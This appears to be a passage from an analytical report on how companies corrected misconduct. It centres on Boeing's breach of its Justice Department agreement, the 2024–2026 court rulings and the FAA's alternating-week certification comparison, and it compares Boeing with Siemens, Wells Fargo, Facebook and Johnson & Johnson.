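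In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement. According to an attachment to the later settlement, the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing had fixed the way it communicated with regulators but breached the agreement by not sufficiently extending its anti-fraud controls to manufacturing and quality. Boeing certifies to the FAA that each finished aircraft is safe to fly, and that certification depends on accurate factory records.

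Boeing's own assessments between 2021 and 2023 found that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver an unsafe aircraft, but senior executives prioritized keeping aircraft moving through the factories. Workers stamp a task to confirm that they have finished it, and employees reported hundreds of cases of improper stamping. Boeing responded with training but did not sufficiently test whether the training worked. In April 2024, it told prosecutors that workers at its South Carolina factory had stamped unfinished steps as complete.

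The breach may not be a repeat offence. The agreement let prosecutors alone decide whether Boeing had broken it, and Boeing said at the time that it had complied. No court has convicted Boeing of a new crime. Nothing in the prosecutors' document indicates that Boeing deceived the FAA about pilot training again. Boeing's fix for the original problem may have lasted, as the prediction about thoroughness would suggest, while a different weakness went unaddressed.

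The lack of a monitor may not explain the missing paperwork at Renton. A monitor would have been appointed over two pilots' dealings with the FAA, and might not have started with factory records. The FAA was already supervising Boeing's factories, and since 2019 it had taken action many times over the rule that workers must record the removal of parts. The NTSB found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix these repeated problems.

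### Boeing in court, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve probation and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea that December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor.

The government then changed course with a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025. Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to victims' families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. It would hire a compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. Prosecutors cited Boeing's progress and the FAA's closer oversight since January 2024.

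O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 but sharply criticised the settlement. *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) notes that the government had earlier insisted that Boeing could not reform without a monitor but now trusted the company to choose its own consultant. O'Connor agreed with the families who objected that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He granted the dismissal because a judge can't refuse one merely for disagreeing with prosecutors about the public interest.

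The families' appeal to the Fifth Circuit failed in March 2026, and the court refused to rehear it in May, according to the case history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The court held that prosecutors could revive the charge if Boeing broke the new agreement, which runs until at least May 2027 unless prosecutors end it early. It had no power to review whether the settlement was wise, so it did not rule on that. Civil cases have continued separately. In one, a federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of an engineer killed in the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

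Outside the courts, the FAA has tested Boeing's work more directly. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022 (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the two sets of inspections produced comparable findings, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all of these certificates again (FAA, 2026).

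This comparison is better evidence than a review of Boeing's written procedures. If Boeing's inspectors had been passing aircraft that the FAA would have stopped, their weeks should have shown fewer problems. The comparison can't rule out defects that both sets of inspectors missed, and Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare the results. The FAA has said it will continue its own inspections and audits. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the FAA cleared the largest version of the aircraft in October 2026, after extensive safety reviews.

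### Speed, depth and checking compared

Among these companies, the speed of the response did not predict later conduct. Johnson & Johnson and Wells Fargo each took a major step within five days, and both later paid for serious violations. Siemens and Boeing were slow, but Siemens avoided further American bribery cases while Boeing breached its agreement within three years. A sample this small could easily miss a real advantage to acting quickly.

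In these histories, the depth and breadth of a correction matter more than its speed. Facebook, Wells Fargo and Boeing each stopped the conduct that had become public, then got into trouble over something similar. Facebook's problems moved from data about purchases to friends' data, Wells Fargo's spread from branch accounts to car loans and mortgages, and Boeing's moved from statements about pilot training to statements about finished aircraft. Siemens made the broadest correction, and its next serious case came after a longer interval and involved a different kind of offence.

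All five companies later faced a penalty or a finding of breach, but on the public record, none resumed exactly the conduct it had reversed. After Facebook retreated from Beacon, people were right to trust that it would not revive the program, but not that it would respect privacy.

Four of the five companies had some outside supervision before their later violations, so supervision alone explains little. The consequences of falling short differed. Facebook's assessor reported every two years but did not stop anything. Wells Fargo could not grow until its regulator was satisfied, and Boeing could not issue its own certificates until the FAA had compared results. The more encouraging parts of Wells Fargo's and Boeing's records came after these stricter arrangements, but those parts are recent, and both companies had been under pressure for years.

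Knowing the outcome also makes explanations too easy to find. In 2018, before the offence by its energy subsidiary, Siemens looked like proof that a company could rebuild itself. In 2023 Boeing's new safety committee and reporting lines could have supported a similar story. Boeing's files already held evidence against it, in reports of missing records and false stamps, but outsiders could see the board's new structure much more easily.
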